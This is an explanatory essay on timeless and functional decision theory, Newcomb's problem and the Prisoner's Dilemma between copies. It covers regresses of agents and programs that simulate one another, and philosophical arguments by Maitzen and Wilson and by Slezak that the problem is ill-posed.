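# Timeless decision theory and the regress of agents that simulate one another

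## Newcomb's problem and the theories of choice

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a theory of rational choice that Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed in 2009 and 2010. It belongs to decision theory, a field between philosophy, economics and mathematics that studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcome. The rival theories in this field mostly agree about everyday choices, but they disagree when somebody has predicted the agent's choice and acted on the prediction, or when two agents reason so similarly that each could guess the other's choice from its own.

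Cases like this can lead to a regress. One way to predict a person is to simulate her reasoning step by step. But if she is reasoning about a predictor, the simulated person must also be reasoning about a predictor, who has simulated someone in turn, and it isn't obvious where the chain stops. Timeless decision theory (TDT) suggests that every agent in the chain runs the same reasoning on the same information, so they all make the same decision, and each may choose as if choosing for all of them. The debate began with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

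### Two boxes and a predictor

William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, thought up the puzzle, and the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). Nozick described a being that has often correctly predicted other people's choices and has never, as far as you know, been wrong about yours. You therefore believe it will almost certainly be right this time too.

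You stand before two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast your choice. If it foresaw that you would take only the opaque box, it put the million inside; if it foresaw that you would take both, it left the opaque box empty. You know these rules, and the predictor knows that you know them. *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Gardner's 1974 column for *Scientific American*, printed a restatement by Nozick in which the predictor also leaves the opaque box empty if it expects you to let a random event decide.

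| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for two-boxing is the dominance argument. The million is already in the box or it isn't, and nothing you do now will change that. If it is there, taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both gets you $1,000 instead of nothing. Either way, you are $1,000 better off with both. If a friend could see into the opaque box from behind, she would want you to take both boxes whatever she saw.

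The argument for one-boxing is based on expected value, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. People who take both boxes almost always leave with $1,000, and people who take only one almost always leave with $1,000,000, so one-boxing has a much higher expected value.

Nozick leaned towards taking two boxes, but he found both arguments powerful and thought the task was to explain what is wrong with one of them. According to Gardner's column, 89 of the first 148 *Scientific American* readers who sent in a solution chose one box and 37 chose both. Another five proposed some form of cheating, 13 held that the conditions were impossible or inconsistent, and four argued that the predictor cannot exist because its existence would lead to a contradiction. Many one-boxers accused two-boxers of trying to outwit the predictor, which Nozick pointed out is unfair. A two-boxer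 expects to find the opaque box empty and to go home with $1,000. She takes both boxes because she thinks that leaving the $1,000 behind would only have made her poorer.

### How good the predictor has to be

The expected-value argument does not need a perfect predictor, or even a very good one. Let p be the probability that the predictor is right about you, whichever choice you make. Then the two options are worth:

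- one-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: (1 − p) × $1,001,000 + p × $1,000, which comes to (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

If the predictor is right with probability p, one-boxing is worth more than two-boxing when p × 1,000,000 > (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000. This simplifies to 2,000,000 × p > 1,001,000, so p must be above 0.5005. At p = 0.5005, both options are worth $500,500. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

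This calculation assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same as the last, which is a simplification when a million is at stake, and that the predictor is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers. The philosopher David Lewis drops both assumptions in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979). He averages the probability that the prediction is right given that you take the thousand and the probability that it is right given that you don't. One-boxing has the higher expected value when this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If value is proportional to money, r is 0.001 and the threshold is again 0.5005. One-boxing can therefore have the higher expected value even if the predictor is usually wrong about two-boxers. If it recognises 95% of one-boxers but only 10% of two-boxers, the average is 0.525, and the expected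 value is $950,000 for one-boxing and $901,000 for two-boxing.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

Dominance arguments can go badly wrong. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. One might conclude that dominance arguments work only when the act doesn't change the probabilities. That would rule out the dominance argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since taking only one box makes it very probable that the box is full.

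Nozick considered this repair and rejected it, because an act can be evidence for something it doesn't cause. His own example involved an inherited disease and a choice between graduate school and professional baseball. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) gives a numerical version, in which an imaginary study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before age 50, compared with 10% of those who don't. Researchers then discover a gene that makes people both fond of gum and prone to abscesses. Among carriers, 89% of chewers and 99% of abstainers die. Among everyone else, 8% of chewers and 11% of abstainers die. Most people who think this through would chew, because gum protects you whether or not you have the gene, even though a friend who heard you had started chewing would have reason to worry that you carry it.

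Two theories of choice grew out of such cases. **Evidential decision theory** (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome, and **causal decision theory** (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects are best. Allan Gibbard and William Harper set out the formal difference in 1978. Both theories weight the value of each outcome by a probability. EDT uses the ordinary conditional probability of a state of the world given the act, while CDT uses the probability that the state would obtain *if* one were to perform the act, which counts only what the act could influence.

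EDT uses the calculation with p above and recommends taking one box, though some philosophers have built refined versions of EDT that recommend taking both. CDT instead uses q, the probability that the million is already in the box, which your choice cannot change. One-boxing is then worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so CDT recommends two-boxing for every value of q, however accurate the predictor is. Causal theorists accept that they will usually end up poorer, and many of them reply that the predictor rewards irrationality.

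### The Prisoner's Dilemma between copies

Newcomb's predictor is an exotic creature, but the same conflict arises between two ordinary players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two people who cannot communicate must each either cooperate or defect. Hofstadter (1985), in *Sanity and Survival*, a reprint of columns from *Scientific American*, uses these payoffs, in dollars:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
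|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 each | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| You defect | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 each |

The two players play only once, so neither can punish the other later or build a reputation. Defecting dominates because it brings 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. If both follow this argument, each gets 1, when each could have had 3 by cooperating.

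Should you cooperate if the other player is a copy of you, with exactly the same thinking and situation? The two of you will make the same choice, so the outcomes of 5 and 0, which require different choices, can't occur.

Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. In his version, each prisoner may take $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the *other* prisoner does not take the thousand. For each prisoner, the other takes the place of the predictor. It doesn't matter who chooses first, or whether they choose at the same time, as long as neither choice affects the other. Lewis thought each prisoner should take the thousand however alike the two are, and that anyone who disagreed with him about one of the problems should disagree about both.

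How closely the players must resemble each other depends on the payoffs. With Hofstadter's numbers, let p be the probability that the other player does whatever you do. Cooperating is worth 3p, and defecting is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 5, or 5 − 4p. An evidential decision theorist therefore cooperates when p is above 5/7, about 0.71, which is much higher than the 0.5005 threshold in Newcomb's problem. For exact copies p is 1, so cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1. A causal decision theorist defects even against an exact copy, because her cooperation would be evidence that the copy cooperates but would not cause it to.

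### Decision algorithms

The word "copy" needs a more precise meaning than resemblance. A *decision algorithm* is the procedure that takes an agent's information as *input* and returns a choice as *output*. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) write plain EDT in this form in *Functional Decision Theory*. The procedure takes in the agent's beliefs and observations, computes the expected value conditional on each available act, and returns the act with the highest value. When the beliefs describe Newcomb's problem with a 99% reliable predictor, the expected values are $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so the output is "one box". Given the same input, an algorithm for CDT returns "both boxes".

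A program is *deterministic* if running it on the same input always gives the same output. Pocket calculators are the standard example. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the Earth will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, and no signal has to pass between them. A program that uses a random number generator is not deterministic unless the random numbers count as part of its input. Input here means everything the program can draw on, including its memories. If two runs differ in any part of their input, determinism alone does not guarantee that their outputs agree.

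Two agents are copies, in the strict sense, when they have the same deterministic algorithm. Given the same input, copies make the same choice. Two different algorithms can also return the same choice on every input, just as two calculators with different circuits can agree on every sum. Yudkowsky and Soares use the term decision *function* for the rule that links inputs to outputs, however it is implemented.

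A deterministic agent still has something to decide. Yudkowsky grants that an agent's exact algorithm and beliefs allow only one output. But the agent doesn't know that output until it has finished deliberating, and its deliberation produces the output. Similarly, a calculator has to do the addition to get 7336, even though no other answer is possible.

### Timeless and functional decision theory

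A precursor of TDT appears in Douglas Hofstadter's *Scientific American* column of June 1983. Hofstadter described a Prisoner's Dilemma that he had put to twenty friends, and argued that truly rational players would cooperate, since reasoning that convinces one must convince them all. He called such players *superrational*. Yudkowsky sketched TDT in online posts in 2009 and set it out in full in his 2010 paper, where he presents it as, among other things, a formal version of superrationality.

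**Timeless decision theory** is the view that an agent should choose as if she were determining the output of the abstract computation behind her choice, wherever it is run. The computation is abstract in that different physical systems can run it, just as two calculators can compute the same sum. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem made its forecast by running the agent's decision algorithm on a description of her situation. That computation then determines both her choice and the forecast, so she considers what would follow from each possible output. The opaque box is full if the output is "one box" and empty if it is "both boxes", so she takes one box. The same reasoning leads her to cooperate with a copy of herself in the prisoner's dilemma.

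Timeless decision theory gives the same answers as EDT in both cases, but the two differ on the chewing gum problem. The gene is correlated with chewing gum but doesn't run anyone's decision algorithm, so a timeless agent treats it as unaffected by her choice, and she chews.

Yudkowsky and Soares published **functional decision theory** (FDT), the successor to TDT, in 2017. An FDT agent chooses the output of its decision function that would have the best outcome. In their counterpart to the gum case, an imaginary lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, but smoking itself does no harm, so an FDT agent smokes. FDT agrees with TDT on all of these cases.

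| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy | Gum or smoking, with a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | both boxes | defect | chew, smoke |
| EDT (plain version) | one box | cooperate | abstain |
| TDT | one box | cooperate | chew, smoke |
| FDT | one box | cooperate | chew, smoke |

The verdicts of timeless and functional decision theory on Newcomb's problem depend on something inside the predictor that matches the agent's own reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares allow this to be a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation, and they compare it to a twin in the predictor's mind. Lewis had already described the most literal way to get such a match, which is to build a replica of the chooser, put it in a replica of the chooser's predicament, and watch whether it takes the thousand.

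## How simulation leads to a regress

Lewis's replica faces a predicament in which somebody has already predicted him. Whether this leads to a regress depends on how the predictor works, and some predictors don't need a replica.

### Why near-perfect prediction seems to need a copy

Statistics alone can make a predictor accurate enough that CDT and EDT recommend different choices. The predictor notes which groups a person belongs to and looks up how people in those groups have chosen. This requires no simulation, so no regress starts. Some agents are also easy to predict perfectly without simulation. If a program does an hour of arithmetic, discards the result and returns "one box", anyone who reads its last line can predict its output.

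The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that a predictor cannot reach an accuracy of, say, 99.99% using statistics about groups. Some people's choices depend on whether they happen to recall a certain memory, or whether their pencil lead breaks mid-calculation. Data about other people help little, because nobody else has had exactly the same brain. Neal thinks the predictor would have to measure the person's brain in detail and then simulate their thoughts. He had already described such a predictor in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006).

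In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2005) gave a more general argument. Suppose that, as you stand in front of the boxes, the predictor reminds you of Andrew, a patronising counsellor at Camp Kirkville who told you off for hiding candy bars under your bed. You decide to choose by counting the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar". The total is 27, an odd number, so you take one box. To foresee this, the predictor has to know which memories would come to you and what words you would use for them.

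You could base your choice on any yes-or-no question about your memories or feelings, taking one box if the answer is yes and both if it is no. Anyone who can reliably predict your choice can then answer that question too. Aaronson therefore calls predicting your choice "you-complete", meaning that whoever can do it can also predict everything else about you. He concludes that the predictor must be running a simulation so detailed that it amounts to a second copy of you.

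This conclusion follows partly from Aaronson's definition of "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. A reader of the post objected that the predictor has to foresee only one choice, and a small part of the brain might be enough for that. Aaronson replied that you can make the choice depend on any part of the brain you like. He compared this with the halting problem, which is to tell whether a given program will ever finish. Anyone who could solve it could also tell whether a program will ever reach a particular state.

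Another reader doubted that people, with their limited minds, can really base a decision on any fact about themselves. Aaronson then put the claim more carefully, saying that the predictor must be able to foresee the choice and whatever else the choice might depend on. This version is easier to defend, and it makes the difficulty of prediction vary with the chooser. Someone who has read Aaronson's post, agrees with it and always takes one box is easy to predict. But a predictor that is almost never wrong about anyone must also be able to predict people who decide by counting letters.

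Tossing a coin doesn't help the chooser. If she takes one box with probability p, and the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability, her expected payoff is p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000. This is highest when p is 1, so she does best by always taking one box. She might instead let her choice depend on something outside her head, but Aaronson was willing to imagine a predictor that simulates her whole environment too. Neal likewise requires the simulation to include the room where she deliberates, and in Newcomb's problem that room contains a box that a predictor has filled.

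### Nested simulation

Call the real chooser level 0 and the simulated chooser level 1. If the simulation is faithful in every respect, the chooser at level 1 also faces a box that a predictor filled after simulating her. That takes a chooser at level 2, who needs one at level 3, and so on. If c₀, c₁, c₂, … are the choices at each level, the rule for the boxes is:

```
the opaque box at level n holds $1,000,000
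    if and only if  c(n+1) = "one box"
```

As a program, the predictor looks like this:

```
predict():
    prediction = predict()       # needed to fill the simulated box
    box = fill(prediction)       # full if "one box", otherwise empty
    return choose(rules, box)    # run the chooser's decision algorithm
```

The first line of `predict` calls `predict`, whose first line calls `predict` again. No call ever gets as far as running the chooser's algorithm.

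This seems wasteful, since the box is opaque and the chooser decides before anyone opens it. In the comments on Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, a reader asked what the simulated person would find in her box. Aaronson answered that it doesn't matter. The million may be there or not, or she may vanish as soon as she has decided. A predictor who takes this view can put anything in the simulated box and stop at level 1. But then the simulated chooser has been told falsely that a predictor foresaw her choice. Whether that spoils the problem depends on how the problem is worded.

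### Mutual simulation

With two players, the loop doesn't depend on how faithfully anyone copies a box. Suppose that A and B are programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each decides by running the other:

```
A():
    if B() == "cooperate": return "cooperate"
    else: return "defect"

B():
    if A() == "cooperate": return "cooperate"
    else: return "defect"
```

To run A you must first run B, which requires running A, and so on. Neither program can finish. Suppose A finishes after some number of steps, a. Those steps include a complete run of B, which takes b steps, and at least one more step to return an answer, so a is at least b + 1. In the same way, b is at least a + 1. Together these make a at least a + 2, which is impossible for any finite number. On a real computer, however fast, the unfinished calls pile up until the memory runs out and the program crashes.

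An agent can get into this loop alone. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of learning agents, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an agent thinking about itself cannot have a perfect model of itself, because it would enter "a sort of infinite loop". A program can contain a complete copy of its own source code, but it cannot run that code to the end as one step in its own run, because it would have to finish before it finished.

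### The regress of conditions

Yudkowsky described a different regress in a 2009 post about problems he could not solve. It starts from the fact that predicting the other player's *choice* is not enough to tell you what to do in the Prisoner's Dilemma. You also need to know how her choice depends on yours. Suppose she can predict you accurately and follows one of four rules. With Hofstadter's payoffs, you get:

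| Her rule | If you cooperate | If you defect | Your better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 5 | defect |
| Always defect | 0 | 1 | defect |
| Do what you do | 3 | 1 | cooperate |
| Do the opposite of what you do | 0 | 5 | defect |

You should cooperate only if she will cooperate if and only if you do. But she has the same payoffs and reasons in the same way, so she isn't simply following one of these four rules. Her cooperation depends on whether *your* cooperation depends on hers:

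```
I cooperate   only if  (you cooperate  if and only if  I cooperate)
You cooperate only if  (I cooperate    if and only if  you cooperate)
```

The brackets have to describe what each player *would* do in response to either choice, not just what both players actually do. Two players who cooperate unconditionally don't meet both conditions, even though their choices match, because a player facing an unconditional cooperator should defect and take the 5.

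A condition on the other player's rule has to specify what kind of rule it is, and this leads to the regress. An order-1 rule responds to the other player's choice, and the table lists all four of these. An order-2 rule responds to the other player's order-1 rule. It can assign either choice to each of the four, so there are 2⁴ = 16 order-2 rules. An order-3 rule responds to the other player's order-2 rule, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 order-3 rules.

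```
order 1:  my choice = f(your choice)
order 2:  my choice = F(your order-1 rule)
order 3:  my choice = G(your order-2 rule)
...
```

"Cooperate only with someone who does what I do" is an order-2 rule. It works against the four players in the table, but it applies only to opponents of order 1. If two players both adopt it, each faces an opponent of order 2, which the rule does not cover. The same problem recurs if both move up to order 3. The rules are undefined for these opponents, so running them faster would not help. This differs from mutual simulation, where a program may be stuck but its next step is still defined. One solution is to let programs read each other's source code, which is a finite text whatever the order of the rule it describes.

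Yudkowsky thought that symmetry could stop the regress in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where you can expect the other player to make the same choice as you. He acknowledged that his theory worked only when you could treat the other agents' decisions as depending only on your own choice. This is true by stipulation in Newcomb's problem and by symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma. He had no general method for cases where several agents have different options and each makes her decision depend on how the others' decisions depend on hers.

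### Two solutions, one or none

We can also forget about running programs and treat the rules as equations. Let a be A's choice and b be B's. The two imitators who never halted then become:

```
a = b
b = a
```

A fixed point is an assignment of choices that makes both equations true. These have two, since both players can cooperate or both can defect. Other rules give other numbers:

| A's rule | B's rule | Fixed points |
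|---|---|---|
| Imitate B | Imitate A | both cooperate, or both defect |
| Imitate B | Always cooperate | both cooperate |
| Imitate B | Do the opposite of A | none |
| Do the opposite of B | Do the opposite of A | one cooperates and the other defects, either way round |

Each player has four order-1 rules to choose from, which makes 16 pairs. In 12 of them, at least one player ignores the other, and the pair has exactly one fixed point because that player's choice determines the other's. A pair of imitators has two fixed points, as does a pair of contrarians. The two pairs that match an imitator with a contrarian have none.

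A single contrarian is enough to cause a contradiction if she does the opposite of her own simulation. Her equation is x = opposite(x), which neither choice satisfies. In Newcomb's problem she could be this program:

```
contrary():
    x = predict(contrary)
    if x == "one box": return "both boxes"
    else: return "one box"
```

No program can correctly predict every agent if some of those agents can run it. Whatever `predict` returns for `contrary`, `contrary` returns the other option, so the prediction is wrong. Alan Turing used a similar argument in 1936 to show that no program solves the halting problem. If `predict` works by simulation, it never returns a prediction for `contrary`, because it runs `contrary`, which runs `predict`, and neither finishes.

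The contradiction arises only if the agent learns the prediction. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, points out that a predictor needs only slightly more computing power than its target, although an agent who is told the prediction can still defy it. The chooser in Newcomb's problem isn't told the prediction and cannot see into the box. A reader of Aaronson's lecture suggested that she could defy it anyway, because her own body is in effect a copy of the predictor's computer, so she need only negate whatever conclusion she reaches. But the negation is one more step in her reasoning, and a faithful simulation includes that step too. If she changes her mind ten times, so does the simulation, and to do the opposite of her *final* choice she would have to know it before she made it.

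In an endless chain of contrarians, each does the opposite of the one at the next level, so that c₀ = opposite(c₁), c₁ = opposite(c₂), and so on. This chain has two fixed points, in which the choices alternate between one box and both, starting with either. The choices can alternate if each contrarian receives the prediction from outside as part of her input, since the inputs then alternate too. If instead every level runs the same deterministic algorithm on the same input, all the choices must be equal, and there is no fixed point. Likewise, the fixed points for the two contrarians in the Prisoner's Dilemma require different choices, which exact copies with the same input cannot make.

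### Whether an answer exists and whether an agent can find it

A regress therefore raises two questions that are easy to run together. One is whether a consistent assignment exists, meaning a fixed point of all the rules. The other is whether an agent can compute it. Here are three programs that each simulate themselves and then do something with the result:

```
stubborn():    x = stubborn();    return "cooperate"
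imitator():    x = imitator();    return x
contrarian():  x = contrarian();  return opposite(x)
```

Treated as equations, these three programs have one, two and no fixed points respectively. When run, they all call themselves forever, so running them can't distinguish one from another. A simulation that never ends is therefore no evidence that the situation it describes is contradictory. For example, `stubborn` never returns an answer, although anyone can read the answer off its last instruction.

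The inference does work in the other direction. If several deterministic agents simulate one another faithfully and all of them finish, each has based its output on what the others actually do. Their outputs therefore satisfy all the rules, so a consistent assignment exists.

Sometimes a consistent assignment also exists but no general method can find it. Another reader of Aaronson's lecture proposed picking a program at random, then taking one box if it eventually halts and both boxes if it runs forever. The program either halts or doesn't, so exactly one choice fits the rule, and a prediction that matches that choice is consistent. But the predictor would have to solve the halting problem to be sure of predicting correctly every time.

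The reader thought that a chooser who met such a predictor could use it to solve the halting problem. Another commenter showed why this fails. The predictor can assume that the program halts and put the million in the box. If the program halts, the prediction was right. If it doesn't, the chooser waits forever and never takes any boxes, so nobody finds out that the predictor was wrong.

Newcomb's story makes sense as long as the prediction and the choice can agree. But a predictor who has to fill an actual box before the chooser walks in also needs a way to work out the choice in time.

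## Whether the regress makes Newcomb's problem impossible to state

Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, argue that nobody can understand Newcomb's problem, let alone solve it. Their regress comes from the words that describe the chooser's situation, so it would arise whether the predictor uses statistics or runs simulations, however reliable the predictor is and however much money is at stake.

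### The argument from the chooser's beliefs

Maitzen and Wilson assume that what it is rational for you to do depends on what you believe. If the transparent box will explode when you touch it but you have no reason to think so, it is still rational in this sense to take it. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. To face Newcomb's problem, you must believe that the contents of the opaque box depend on a prediction of how many boxes you will take. Without this belief you have no reason to leave the $1,000 behind, so taking both boxes is trivially right.
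2. A prediction of how many boxes you will take is about your choice in certain circumstances. Anyone who wants to describe what you believe has to specify those circumstances.
3. They can't be circumstances in which you lack the belief. You would obviously take both boxes there, so you would in effect believe that the predictor expected this and left the opaque box empty. Taking both would be trivially right once more, and Newcomb's problem is not supposed to be trivial.
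4. They must therefore be circumstances in which you have the belief. But the belief is about a prediction of how many boxes you will take, so step 2 applies again.
5. The description never ends. Nobody can understand an infinitely long description, so nobody understands Newcomb's problem.

Each round of the argument makes the description longer:

```
how many boxes you will take
how many boxes you will take when you believe there is a prediction of
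    how many boxes you will take
how many boxes you will take when you believe there is a prediction of
    how many boxes you will take when you believe there is a prediction of
        how many boxes you will take
...
```

The natural response is that the prediction is about what you will do in the circumstances you are in now. Maitzen and Wilson don't accept this, because they would then ask what those circumstances are.

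They find a similar regress in the Prisoner's Dilemma when it is played only once. Player A's payoff depends on whether B cooperates, and a rational player, they say, cooperates only if she believes her opponent will too. If the players also believe everything that follows from their beliefs, then A's payoff depends on whether B believes that A believes that B believes, and so on without end. They think the repeated game may avoid this regress, because a player can use Tit-for-Tat, cooperating first and then copying the opponent's previous move, without believing that the opponent will cooperate.

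This second argument has a gap. A player gets a higher payoff by defecting even if she is certain that the other will cooperate. Maitzen and Wilson know that many philosophers think a rational player never cooperates in a single game. They correctly point out that their premise allows for this, since "she cooperates only if she believes the other will" is true of somebody who never cooperates. But such a player's choice doesn't depend on her beliefs, so neither does her opponent's payoff. To get the endless chain, Maitzen and Wilson would need players who cooperate if *and only if* they expect cooperation.

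### Replies to three objections

One might try to do without the prediction and just stipulate the probabilities. The opaque box is very likely to be full given that you take it alone, and very likely to be empty given that you take both. Maitzen and Wilson reply that the story of the predictor is what makes these probabilities believable when your choice has no influence on the box. They add that the regress comes back anyway. The probability that the box is full given that you take one box is a fraction:

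```
P(full, given one box)  =  P(full and one box) / P(one box)
```

The probability of a full box given one-boxing is a fraction with P(one box) as its denominator, so it has no value if P(one box) is zero. The argument is that a rational chooser gives zero probability to taking one box unless she accepts that doing so makes a full box likely. But she can accept that only if the fraction has a value, which requires her to have already given one-boxing more than zero probability.

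The word "already" causes the trouble. Each condition requires the other, but neither has to come first. A chooser who thinks there is a 30% chance that she will take one box, and who accepts the stipulated probabilities, meets both conditions at once. A chooser who meets neither is also consistent, so there are two fixed points, as there were for the two imitators in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

An anonymous referee objected that all of game theory is circular in this way. Player A is rational if she picks the strategy with the highest expected payoff, assuming that B is rational, and B is rational by the same definition with the names swapped. Maitzen and Wilson answer that nobody could learn what "rational" means from such a definition. They are right, but game theory doesn't need that definition. It can use the Nash equilibrium, which is defined without the word "rational" as a set of choices,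 one for each player, such that no player would gain by changing only her own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, you can check all four pairs of choices against the payoff table and find that only mutual defection is an equilibrium.

The remaining objection is that people seem to understand the idea of an omniscient God who foresees their actions, even though this idea leads to a similar regress. Someone who believes that God foresees her actions must also think that God foresees what she will do given that belief, and so on. Maitzen and Wilson answer that they don't claim to understand the idea.

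That answer is harder to give about ordinary life. Suppose a teacher tells her class that she has written down how many of them will raise a hand when she stops talking. The pupils' belief in this prediction is one of the circumstances in which they decide whether to raise their hands. If Maitzen and Wilson are right, her announcement also needs an infinitely long description. But the pupils understand the announcement, and they can check her number by counting hands.

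### Newcomb's problem as a disguised Liar paradox

Peter Slezak also thinks that Newcomb's problem has no right answer, but for a different reason. The Liar paradox concerns the sentence "This sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. Slezak (1998), in *Rational Decision Theory*, traces such paradoxes to the combination of self-reference and negation. Self-reference alone doesn't produce a contradiction, as "This sentence is true" shows. Self-reference can also run through several sentences, as when one sentence is "The next sentence is true" and the next is "The previous sentence is false". Slezak thinks the predictor plays the part of the extra sentence, so that when the chooser thinks about the predictor, she is really thinking about her own choice.

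To show this, he replaces the two boxes with a simpler pair, X and Y. The predictor puts a million dollars in whichever box he expects you not to choose. You lean towards X, realise that the money must then be in Y, switch to Y, realise that the predictor has foreseen the switch, and so on. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, puts the original problem into the same form, in which you choose the opposite of what the predictor expects, and he expects what you choose, so you choose the opposite of what you choose.

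Slezak also answers Maitzen and Wilson directly. He thinks that they noticed something important but that their regress is only a symptom of a circle that anyone can understand. They had compared Newcomb's problem to the Liar sentence, which on one common view looks meaningful but states nothing. He replies that the Liar sentence is paradoxical precisely because we understand it.

Slezak's formula doesn't fit the original problem, though, because nobody in it has to do the opposite of what the predictor foresaw. Counting consistent solutions for a predictor who is always right makes the difference plain:

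| Case | Consistent solutions |
|---|---|
| "This sentence is false" | none |
| "This sentence is true" | two: it is true, or it is false |
| Newcomb's problem | two: one-boxing foreseen and chosen, or two-boxing foreseen and chosen |
| Boxes X and Y | two: X foreseen and chosen, or Y foreseen and chosen |
| Boxes X and Y, if you must also find the money | none |

Even the X and Y game is consistent, although you lose it every time. It becomes contradictory only if we add that you must win. Similarly, a chooser in Newcomb's problem might insist on leaving with $1,001,000, which requires the predictor to be wrong. But as Nozick pointed out, two-boxers don't expect to outwit the predictor. By Slezak's own test, Newcomb's problem belongs with "This sentence is true", because it has self-reference without negation.

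Slezak's proposed experiment also counts against his view. Electrodes on the scalp can pick up brain activity that begins about 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of deciding. Slezak suggests connecting them to a computer that fills the opaque box or leaves it empty depending on this signal. He thinks subjects would then face exactly the same choice as in Newcomb's problem, and in *Realizing Newcomb's Problem* (2013) he again proposes an experiment that he considers easy to carry out. But a logically impossible situation can't be set up in a laboratory, so if the electrodes can do the predictor's job, the situation is consistent.

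### Finite texts that describe themselves

Maitzen and Wilson claim that no finite number of words can describe the chooser's circumstances. This is false, because a finite text can refer to itself without using a word like "this". Take the following instruction:

```
Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:
"Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"
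```

If you do as it says, you end up with a copy of the whole instruction. The same trick works for Newcomb's problem:

```
You face two boxes and believe that someone has predicted how many you
will take in the situation that one can describe by writing the following
phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "You face two boxes and
believe that someone has predicted how many you will take in the situation
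that one can describe by writing the following phrase twice, the second
time in quotation marks:"
```

Writing the quoted phrase twice in this way reproduces the same 68 words. The text therefore describes a chooser who believes in a prediction about the situation the text itself describes.

In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved a general result of this kind for programs, now called the recursion theorem. For any program f that takes two inputs, there is a program e that satisfies the following equation for every input y:

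```
e(y)  =  f(text of e, y)
```

Anything you can program a computer to do with a text, you can also program it to do with the program's own text, without needing an infinite text. If f counts the characters in its first input, then e reports its own length. If f reasons about a description of a room, then e can reason about a room in which somebody is using e to make predictions.

Beliefs about beliefs allow a similar shortcut. Game theorists often assume that the rules of a game are *common knowledge*, which means that both players know the rules, both know that both know them, both know *that*, and so on. Maitzen and Wilson mention this regress in a note and leave it aside, unsure whether it does any harm. Instead of writing out the list, one can define common knowledge as a fixed point:

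```
C  =  both players know that (the rules hold, and C)
```

If C is true, both players know the rules. Both also know C, and C implies that both know the rules, so both know that both know the rules. Repeating this step gives each later item on the list. This assumes that the players draw all the logical consequences of what they know. A contradiction also satisfies the equation, since nobody can know a contradiction and both sides would therefore be false. Logicians therefore define C as the weakest statement that satisfies the equation, and in the standard models of knowledge this is equivalent to the infinite list. If a host reads the rules aloud to two players at one table, and each sees the other listening, they have common knowledge without thinking through the list.

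### Whether this answers Maitzen and Wilson

Maitzen and Wilson could concede all this and still say that the 68 words mean nothing. "This sentence is true", for example, is short and consistent, but it is hard to say what it claims. A reader trying to interpret a self-referring text may keep returning to the text without finding any content.

A regress alone doesn't refute anything. In the philosopher Wieland's general schema for such arguments, a contradiction follows only when we add premises about why the regress is unacceptable. Maitzen and Wilson need the premise that you must spell out the circumstances of a choice to understand a prediction about it. This is doubtful, because you can pick out a choice by its time and place. Your belief in the prediction may affect how many boxes you take, as may what you ate for breakfast, but a prediction of your choice doesn't have to mention either.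 The predictor can write "one" or "two" on a slip of paper, and anyone can compare it with the number of boxes you carry out. With "This sentence is true", there is nothing to check but the sentence itself. The self-describing text shows that the problem can be written down, and the slip of paper is a reason to think that it is also meaningful.

Apart from Slezak, few philosophers have replied in print. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists six works that cite Maitzen and Wilson, though the list may be incomplete. In one of them, *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, Burgess (2012) tries to restore the problem's legitimacy against Maitzen and Wilson, Slezak, and the logician Graham Priest. Wolpert and Benford (2010) make a milder complaint in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*. They model the problem with Bayes nets, diagrams of how the probabilities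 of different events depend on one another, and find that the arguments for one-boxing and two-boxing assume different nets. If they are right, the problem is missing a detail that could be supplied in a sentence.

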